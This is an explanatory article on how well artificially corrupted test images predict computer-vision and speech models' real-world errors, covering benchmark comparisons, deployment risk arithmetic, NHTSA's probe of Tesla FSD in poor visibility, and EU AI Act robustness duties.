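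Artificial corruption can help to forecast a model's real error rate if the tester already has real results for other models. Wei and colleagues used 44 classifiers and both sets of photographs. They fitted a formula that predicts a classifier's accuracy on the photographs from its results on clean and artificially corrupted pictures, then applied it to classifiers they had left out of the fitting. Under mild conditions, where the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy, the predictions missed by about three percentage points on average. The formula was fitted to other classifiers' results under the same camera settings, so it could replace testing another classifier on those photographs. These results don't show whether it would work for a new camera or a new site.

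### The ranking of models

Someone relying on the simulated speech in the CHiME results above would have made two wrong choices. The standard features had a lower error rate than the envelope features on simulated speech (9.7% against 10.0%) but a higher one on real speech (14.0% against 12.0%). The echo-removal method raised the standard system's error rate from 9.7% to 13.3% on simulated speech but lowered it slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%, on real speech.

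*Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021) gave a recogniser an additional learned summary of each recording. On the next challenge's test data, its error rate fell from 11.68% to 10.29% for real speech but stayed about the same for simulated speech, at 11.98% before and 12.03% after.

Simulated data can also overstate improvements. In a 2023 competition to improve speech for hearing aids, five teams beat the baseline on simulated data. Four still beat it on measured data, but by much less, according to *Overview Of The 2023 Icassp Sp Clarity Challenge* (2023). One possible cause it lists is that the simulation used speech recorded close to a studio microphone, and people talk differently to a microphone across the room. The organisers had not yet established which cause mattered most. The apartment simulation, by contrast, put all six combinations of recogniser and microphone method in the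 right order.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* compared artificial corruption with real weather, using models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. It tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in rain, snow and fog.

The last column of the table shows the share of model pairs that both tests would put in the same order, calculated from each correlation r as ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This formula assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. Guessing the order of each pair would give 50%.

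| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. The researchers suggest that blending a picture with a partly transparent layer of ice may affect models similarly to real fog. The brightness corruption matched night poorly, which is less surprising because it makes pictures lighter.

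A good average can coexist with these poor matches because averaging cancels out differences between conditions. Suppose a model's score in any condition is the sum of its general quality and an unrelated quirk for that condition. Let quality have a variance of 1 across models and each quirk a variance of 2. The correlation between artificial fog and real fog is then

1/(1 + 2) = 0.33

If the tester averages 15 artificial conditions and four real ones, most of the quirks cancel, and the correlation rises to

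1/√((1 + 2/15)(1 + 2/4)) = 0.77

These values are close to the published 0.349 and 0.759, even though the artificial fog scores in this example contain no information specific to real fog. A correlation of 0.759 is therefore possible without any realistic corruption in the test, though the example doesn't prove that the street-scene models behave this way. Because the study correlated raw scores, some of the agreement may also come from some models being better on every kind of picture, including clean ones.

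The researchers conclude that models can be compared without photographing real bad conditions. That is reasonable for narrowing down a long list of models, but not for choosing one to use on a foggy road. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) repeats the conclusion with a larger benchmark, but it comes from the same research group, so it is not independent confirmation. In *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence*, Chong (2026) studies models that match points between pictures and reports that the broad findings held on both simulated and real tests. This is compatible with the street-scene results, since broad findings can hold even when individual corruptions are unrealistic.

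In the ImageNet-ES study, the artificial test would have led to the wrong choice of training method. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further in several ways and tested each version on clean pictures, ImageNet-C and their own photographs. "Digital alterations" in the table include AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods designed to improve robustness.

| Added to the training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
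|---|---|---|---|
| Only cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Digital alterations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real photographs of the screen | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digitally altered pictures added 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the real photographs. Training on real photographs had an advantage partly because the test pictures came from the same camera and studio. The result for digital alterations may also depend on how short the additional training was. Another ResNet-50, trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, scored 61.4% across the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but it was also trained on a larger set of pictures.

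### A tracker that gets lost and one that drifts

Rankings are harder to predict when a system builds each answer on earlier ones. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested three programs that work out a moving camera's path from its video. ORB-SLAM2 matches distinctive points using hand-written rules. DPVO and DROID-SLAM use learned image matching. DPVO follows a limited number of small patches, while DROID-SLAM compares whole frames and can later correct the entire path.

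The researchers corrupted one recorded drive in 115 ways by applying 23 effects at five severities each: 13 simple image effects such as noise and blur, seven effects from Kar and colleagues' depth-aware set, and three that combined changed contrast with brightness, fog or rain. They looked at two kinds of failure.

ORB-SLAM2 often lost track, so it returned a usable path in only 37 of 63 runs with simple corruptions and 15 of 23 with depth-aware ones. Losing track is at least easy to detect, and a car can respond by relying on other sensors.

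A program that drifts keeps reporting positions, but they become increasingly wrong. An error of one centimetre per metre, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 metres after a kilometre, although no single step is obviously wrong. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path in every corrupted run, but their typical position error often exceeded 100 metres under depth-aware and combined corruptions. Even on clean video, their median errors over 11 drives were 65 and 82 metres.

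Reporting only the average position error would hide this difference. If a program loses track on the hardest runs, its average covers only the easier ones, because position error can't be measured without a usable path. Thomas and colleagues therefore report the share of runs with a usable path first, then the error on those runs.

The ranking of the two learned trackers depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 settings with simple corruptions, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 settings with depth-aware corruptions and in 14 of 15 with combined ones.

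Thomas and colleagues compared the combined corruptions with real drives to see which ranking held in practice. The table shows which tracker had the smaller error and by how much.

| Artificial condition | Real drive | Better on artificial | Better on real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
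| Brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | DPVO by 10.85 m |

Two of the three rankings from the artificial conditions held in the real drives, which is weak evidence that the artificial test works. With two trackers and three conditions, guessing by coin toss would give at least two correct rankings half the time. DROID-SLAM also did better in every artificial condition, so always choosing it would have worked equally well. The real drives followed different routes from the artificial ones, and the researchers kept only one run per condition.

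The reversal between simple and depth-aware corruptions is better supported, because the route and the true positions stayed the same. Making the corruption more elaborate can therefore change the recommendation drawn from a test. It is still unclear whether the depth-aware version is a more accurate guide to performance in real weather, because the comparison with real drives used the combined corruptions.

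More severe corruption did not always increase tracking error. As depth-aware rain increased from level 1 to level 5, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres. Heavier rain may have changed which parts of the scene the program could use, but each setting was run only once, so the drop may also be partly due to chance.

### Which pictures will fail

Rephotographing pictures takes time, so a tester with a limited budget would like to start with the ones most likely to fail. Wei and colleagues tested whether artificial corruption can identify these pictures by predicting harmful flips, one of their five paired outcomes.

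For each of the 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it labelled correctly when clean. They made 18 corrupted copies of each, using nine corruptions at severities 2 and 4, and computed

U = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₈)/18

where p₁ to p₁₈ are the probabilities that the classifier gave to the correct label on the 18 copies. A low U suggests that the classifier's answer is fragile. They ranked the pictures from lowest to highest U, selected the first 20%, and checked how many of the failures on the real photographs were among them.

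They compared this with the classifier's confidence on the clean picture and with an average over 18 ordinary edits such as small shifts and rotations. The table gives the share of failures found under mild conditions.

| How the tester chooses 20% of the pictures | Photographed from a screen | Photographed from a print |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
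| Lowest average over ordinary edits | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average over corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |

Suppose a classifier gets 300 clean pictures right but fails on 50 of them when they are photographed from a screen. This is close to the average failure rate in the experiment. If the tester can photograph only 60 of the pictures, choosing them at random finds about 10 of the 50 failures at these rates. Choosing by the classifier's confidence on the clean pictures finds 29, and choosing by its results on corrupted copies finds about 34. Most of the improvement over random choice is therefore available without any corruption test, but finding the extra five failures takes only computing time.

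The figures for prints are lower partly because so many pictures failed. Under mild print conditions, classifiers failed on about 36% of the pictures they had labelled correctly when clean. Even a perfect choice of a fifth of the pictures would have found only 64% of those failures on average.

The method works because some pictures are fragile, not because some kinds of object are difficult. Wei and colleagues showed this by replacing each picture's U with that of another picture from the same class. The AUROC for telling pictures that failed from those that didn't then fell from 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, which is close to chance.

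The advantage almost disappeared under harsher conditions. When classifiers averaged less than 20% accuracy on the photographs, selecting 20% of the screen pictures using the corrupted copies found 21.0% of failures, compared with 20.8% using clean confidence. About 91% of the pictures failed, so even a perfect selection would have found only about 22% of the failures. For prints under such conditions, the AUROC was only 0.51, so U was barely better than chance at distinguishing failures from the few pictures classified correctly.

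A tester doesn't need all 18 copies, since six chosen at random kept 81% of the advantage over clean confidence for screens and 92% for prints. The result also held on the other half of the picture collection, though that test used the same classifiers and camera settings. People have not yet reviewed the recaptured pictures, so some failures may be on pictures that nobody could recognise.

A biologist can't photograph the same coyote again in fog, but could print labelled pictures and photograph the prints with the camera trap at dusk. Choosing only the pictures most likely to fail would reveal weaknesses quickly but overstate the error rate. In the example above, about 34 of the 60 selected pictures fail, or 57%, while the failure rate over all 300 is 17%. To estimate the overall rate, the biologist would also need to photograph a random sample of prints.

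## From a test score to a claim about deployment

After testing classifiers in fog, real or artificial, the biologist still has to decide whether one of them is good enough to use. People usually get from a score to that decision by an argument like this:

1. The model made few errors on a corruption test.
2. The tested corruptions are the ones that will occur in use.
3. The score weights them by how often they will occur.
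4. The tested system is the one that will run in the field.
5. The score reflects the errors that matter to the user.
6. Conditions will stay as they were during the test.
7. Therefore the model will be reliable in use.

"Reliable" has to mean something measurable, such as an expected cost per input below some limit. That cost is

R = Σ_c w_c Σ_e k_e · P(e | c)

where w_c is the share of inputs that arrive in condition c (clean inputs included), k_e is the cost of error e, and P(e | c) is the probability that the deployed system makes that error in that condition. An average over ImageNet-C gives every corruption the same weight, gives clean pictures no weight, and treats all errors as equally costly. It also measures P for the model alone. Few camera owners would choose those values for their own site, so the argument depends on how much the differences matter.

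### Corruptions missing from the test

No list of corruptions is complete. ImageNet-C, for example, has none that imitates nightfall. Even a corruption named after a real condition may imitate it poorly. In the street-scene comparison, tests on artificial fog and real fog would rank only about 61% of pairs of models in the same order.

An owner can still limit how much the missing corruptions matter. Suppose the tested conditions make up a share v of the inputs, and the model errs on 5% of those. Even if it got every other input wrong, its overall error rate would be

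0.05v + (1 − v)

which is 6.9% when v is 98%. To estimate v, the owner can look through a random sample of recent pictures and count those with a fault that the test left out. If 300 independent pictures contain none, the rule of three puts the untested share below about 1%. The 5% has to come from real recordings, or from artificial corruptions that somebody has checked against them.

This works well for a wildlife survey, where a few extra errors do little harm, but less well where one error can kill. If the untested 2% includes a stopped lorry in low sun, an overall error rate of 6.9% is little help in judging the risk of hitting it.

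### How often noise occurs and what errors cost

Suppose model A errs on 5% of clean inputs and 60% of noisy ones, while model B errs on 8% and 30%. If a tester averages the two conditions equally, A's error rate is 32.5% and B's is 19%, so B looks much better. But an equal average describes a camera with noise in half its pictures. If a share q of the inputs is noisy, the error rates in per cent are

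A: 5 + 55q, B: 8 + 22q

and they are equal when q = 3/33, or about 9%.

| Share of noisy inputs | Errors of A | Errors of B | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | 8.4% | A |
| 5% | 7.8% | 9.1% | A |
| 9.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | Equal |
| 20% | 16.0% | 12.4% | B |
| 50% | 32.5% | 19.0% | B |

Noise is more common at some sites than at others, so no single set of weights in a public benchmark, equal or otherwise, can be right for everybody. That is a good reason to publish the result for each condition separately and let users apply their own weights. They don't need to know q exactly. The biologist only has to find out whether q is above or below 9% at the site. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen pictures are noisy, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9.0%. That is just enough to favour A, provided the sample covers the same seasons as the planned use.

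The choice can change again if errors in noise cost more than errors on clean inputs. Say they cost k times as much. The expected costs per 100 inputs are then

A: 5(1 − q) + 60qk, B: 8(1 − q) + 30qk

and B is cheaper when k is greater than (1 − q)/(10q). With 5% of inputs noisy, that threshold is 1.9. If an error in noise costs four times as much, A costs 16.8 and B 13.6, although A makes fewer errors. A car might fit this pattern, because a driver who can't see the road well either is less likely to catch the system's mistake.

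How much harm a model does also depends on the kind of error it makes. Suppose A and B detect whether the road ahead is blocked. In 100 noisy scenes, A's 60 errors are 58 false alarms and 2 missed obstacles, while B's 30 errors are 10 false alarms and 20 missed obstacles. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, A's total is 78 and B's is 210, so B is more dangerous in noise even though it makes half as many errors.

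Plain accuracy is a sensible default for a tester who doesn't know how people will use the model, but it is misleading when the report gives nothing else. A table of errors by type and condition lets the model's owner work out how serious those errors would be for a particular use, even one the tester didn't consider.

### Changes to the system and its surroundings

Laboratories often test a model on one computer and install it on another. In the *SysNoise* experiments, differences in image decoding, resizing and number format together lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about four percentage points. A method that adapts during use may also miss deadlines that the laboratory test didn't impose. A tester can avoid most of these problems by running the test on the device itself, at the speed real inputs arrive.

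The problem returns with the next software update. Retesting takes little work if the tester has kept a fixed set of pictures, but the results have to be compared separately for each condition. For example, an update might lower A's error rate on clean inputs from 5% to 4% but raise it on noisy ones from 60% to 75%. If 5% of inputs are noisy, the overall error rate falls slightly, from 7.75% to 7.55%, even though A does much worse on noisy inputs.

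Conditions can change even if the system doesn't. A lens gets scratched, or snow covers a hillside. Drivers who find that a system copes with light mist may start leaving it on in thicker fog. If the share of noisy inputs rises from 5% to 20%, B's overall error rate rises from 9.1% to 12.4%, even though its error rate on each kind of input stays the same.

Nobody can test next year's conditions in advance, but a model's owner can watch for some of the changes. The biologist can count foggy pictures without identifying the animals in them, so monthly updates to the weight given to each condition take little work. But finding out whether accuracy within each condition has changed, for example because a new species has arrived, still requires a small labelled sample.

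### Safeguards around the model

A deployed model is usually part of a larger system, and the rest of that system can make a weak model safe to use or cancel out a strong model's advantages.

Redundant sensors help most when they fail at different times. If a camera misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, a radar misses 5%, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian 0.5% of the time. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian from both sensors in 2% of cases, the combined miss rate is at least 2%. How the system combines the sensors also matters. If it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses fewer pedestrians but raises nearly as many false alarms as the two sensors combined.

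A check that rejects bad input can change which model is better. Suppose 20% of inputs are noisy, and model B makes fewer errors than model A when there is no check. An engineer then adds a check that sends 80% of noisy inputs and 2% of clean ones to a person.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without the check | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| Error rate on inputs that pass the check | 7.7% | 9.1% |

A is now the better model, and it stays better until about 33% of the inputs are noisy, compared with 9% before. The calculation assumes that the noisy inputs that pass are no harder than the others. However, a person has to handle 17.6% of all inputs.

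Whether that person can help depends on time. The biologist can look at a rejected picture a month later, but a driver may have only seconds. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 109 metres

so the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a warning based on seeing the obstacle is always too late. The system would have to recognise the fog itself and slow to about 20 metres per second, or hand over control earlier.

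Developers can also restrict a system to certain conditions, called its operational design domain. If a car won't engage its driver assistance in fog, its developers don't have to show that it can drive safely in fog, and the system receives a smaller share of noisy inputs. A limit on roads or regions requires only a map, but a limit on visibility requires a detector that works in the same conditions that degrade the cameras, so that detector has to be tested as carefully as the model.

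### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether that software works.

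NHTSA's investigation began in October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla had until 12 August to answer 24 requests for information, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026 no recall or closing notice had followed, so the defect remains an allegation.

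The evidence so far comes from nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, reports that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes found in Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When the engineering analysis opened, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not yet say which version cars on the road were running.

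A benchmark on foggy pictures would have measured only whether FSD recognised the vehicle ahead. The crash records also show whether the system detected that its view was degraded, when it warned the driver and whether that left time to act. A table of right and wrong detections ignores timing, so a detector that recognises fog half a second before impact counts as correct even though it is too late to help the driver. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA therefore asked for the detector's error counts and the intervals between the first sign of reduced visibility, the alert and FSD's disengagement. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could compare those distances directly with a car's stopping distance.

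Some of NHTSA's requests concern the balance between missed warnings and false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor during 1% of driving time, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the others. Only about 32% of its alarms are correct, and drivers may learn to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more periods of poor visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla which changes it had made to reduce false detections and how much those changes had increased missed detections. It also asked why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The public documents don't give Tesla's reasons.

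NHTSA also wants to know whether drivers understand the system's limits. It listed public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD can operate in all conditions, and asked the company whether each was accurate. Image benchmarks don't measure how such statements affect a driver's attention.

However, investigators can't calculate an error rate from the nine crashes. They chose those crashes because something had gone wrong, and NHTSA thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those totals don't separate foggy miles from clear ones. Ten fog crashes in a billion miles would mean one crash per million foggy miles if 1% of the miles were foggy, but one per five million if 5% were. To decide whether FSD is safer than a person in fog, investigators would also need the crash rate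 of human drivers in similar fog.

General safety statistics are a poor measure of how well a system drives in poor visibility. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and wrote that Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete figures to promote FSD. The letter also criticised dangerous gaps in the regulator's data collection. Even a correct average over all driving would mostly reflect miles in good visibility, just as an average over a camera's pictures mostly reflects clear ones.

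Nine crashes can refute a strong claim. For example, a single crash with no warning disproves the claim that the system always warns in time. Crashes can also reveal a failure that testers did not think to simulate. Testers can then reproduce it in a benchmark under controlled conditions to measure how often it occurs and check whether an update has fixed it.

### What European law and technical standards require

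Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The article lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later learning.

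The article prescribes no corruption test, severity level or minimum score. Article 9 of the Act requires developers to set metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test against them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that users can expect and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect either.

There is a good reason to leave the threshold open. A rule that no model may err on more than 40% of noisy inputs would exclude A even at a site where only 2% of inputs are noisy and A makes fewer errors overall than B. But a developer who sets the threshold also has a reason to choose an easy one. Having to define it beforehand stops the developer from adjusting it after seeing the result, though not from making it too lenient at the start.

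These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain recruitment systems. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Driver assistance in cars comes under separate EU vehicle law, so Article 15 would not apply directly to FSD. A classifier that only labels wildlife would not normally count as high-risk.

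The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards before the duties begin, and Danish Standards reports that work on the European ones continues. Existing international standards mostly describe procedures. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use mathematical proof to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate for the situation, such as when glare blinds a working camera. Neither sets a universal list of corruptions or a pass mark, so a company that follows both still has to justify its own choice of test conditions.

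### What a test report has to state

A test report can support a deployment claim if it gives readers enough information to check each premise of the argument.

| Premise | Information in the report |
|---|---|
| The corruptions match those in use | Every corruption and its settings, whether it was synthetic or physical, whether similar examples were in the training data, and the share of field inputs that fit none of the tested conditions |
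| The weights match their frequency | Results for each condition, including clean input, with the number of independent scenes and the source of the frequencies |
| The tested system is the deployed one | Versions of the model, software and device, time per answer, any adaptation during use, and the safeguards that were active |
| The score reflects the important errors | Errors by type, their assumed costs, the share of inputs the system rejects, the error rate on the rest, and how much time a person has to respond |
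| Conditions stay the same | Dates and places of testing, the changes that require a new test, and the owner's plan for noticing them |

The sample determines how precise the claim can be. Suppose the biologist picks one picture at random from each of 1,000 animal visits between October and March and labels them by hand. The classifier gets 44 of 950 clear pictures wrong and 18 of 50 foggy ones. Its overall error rate is 6.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 8%. Its error rate in fog is 36%, but the interval runs from 23% to 51% because the sample has so few foggy pictures.

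Labelling another 350 foggy pictures would narrow the interval for fog to about 31% to 41%, if the rate stayed at 36%. The biologist should use those extra pictures only for the fog estimate, because adding them to the overall total would make fog look more common than it is.

With the original sample, the biologist could write, "With this version of the software, the classifier mislabels about 5% to 8% of pictures taken at the sampled sites from October to March. It mislabels between a quarter and a half of the foggy ones, so a person should check those." The statement does not cover summer, another camera or the next software update.
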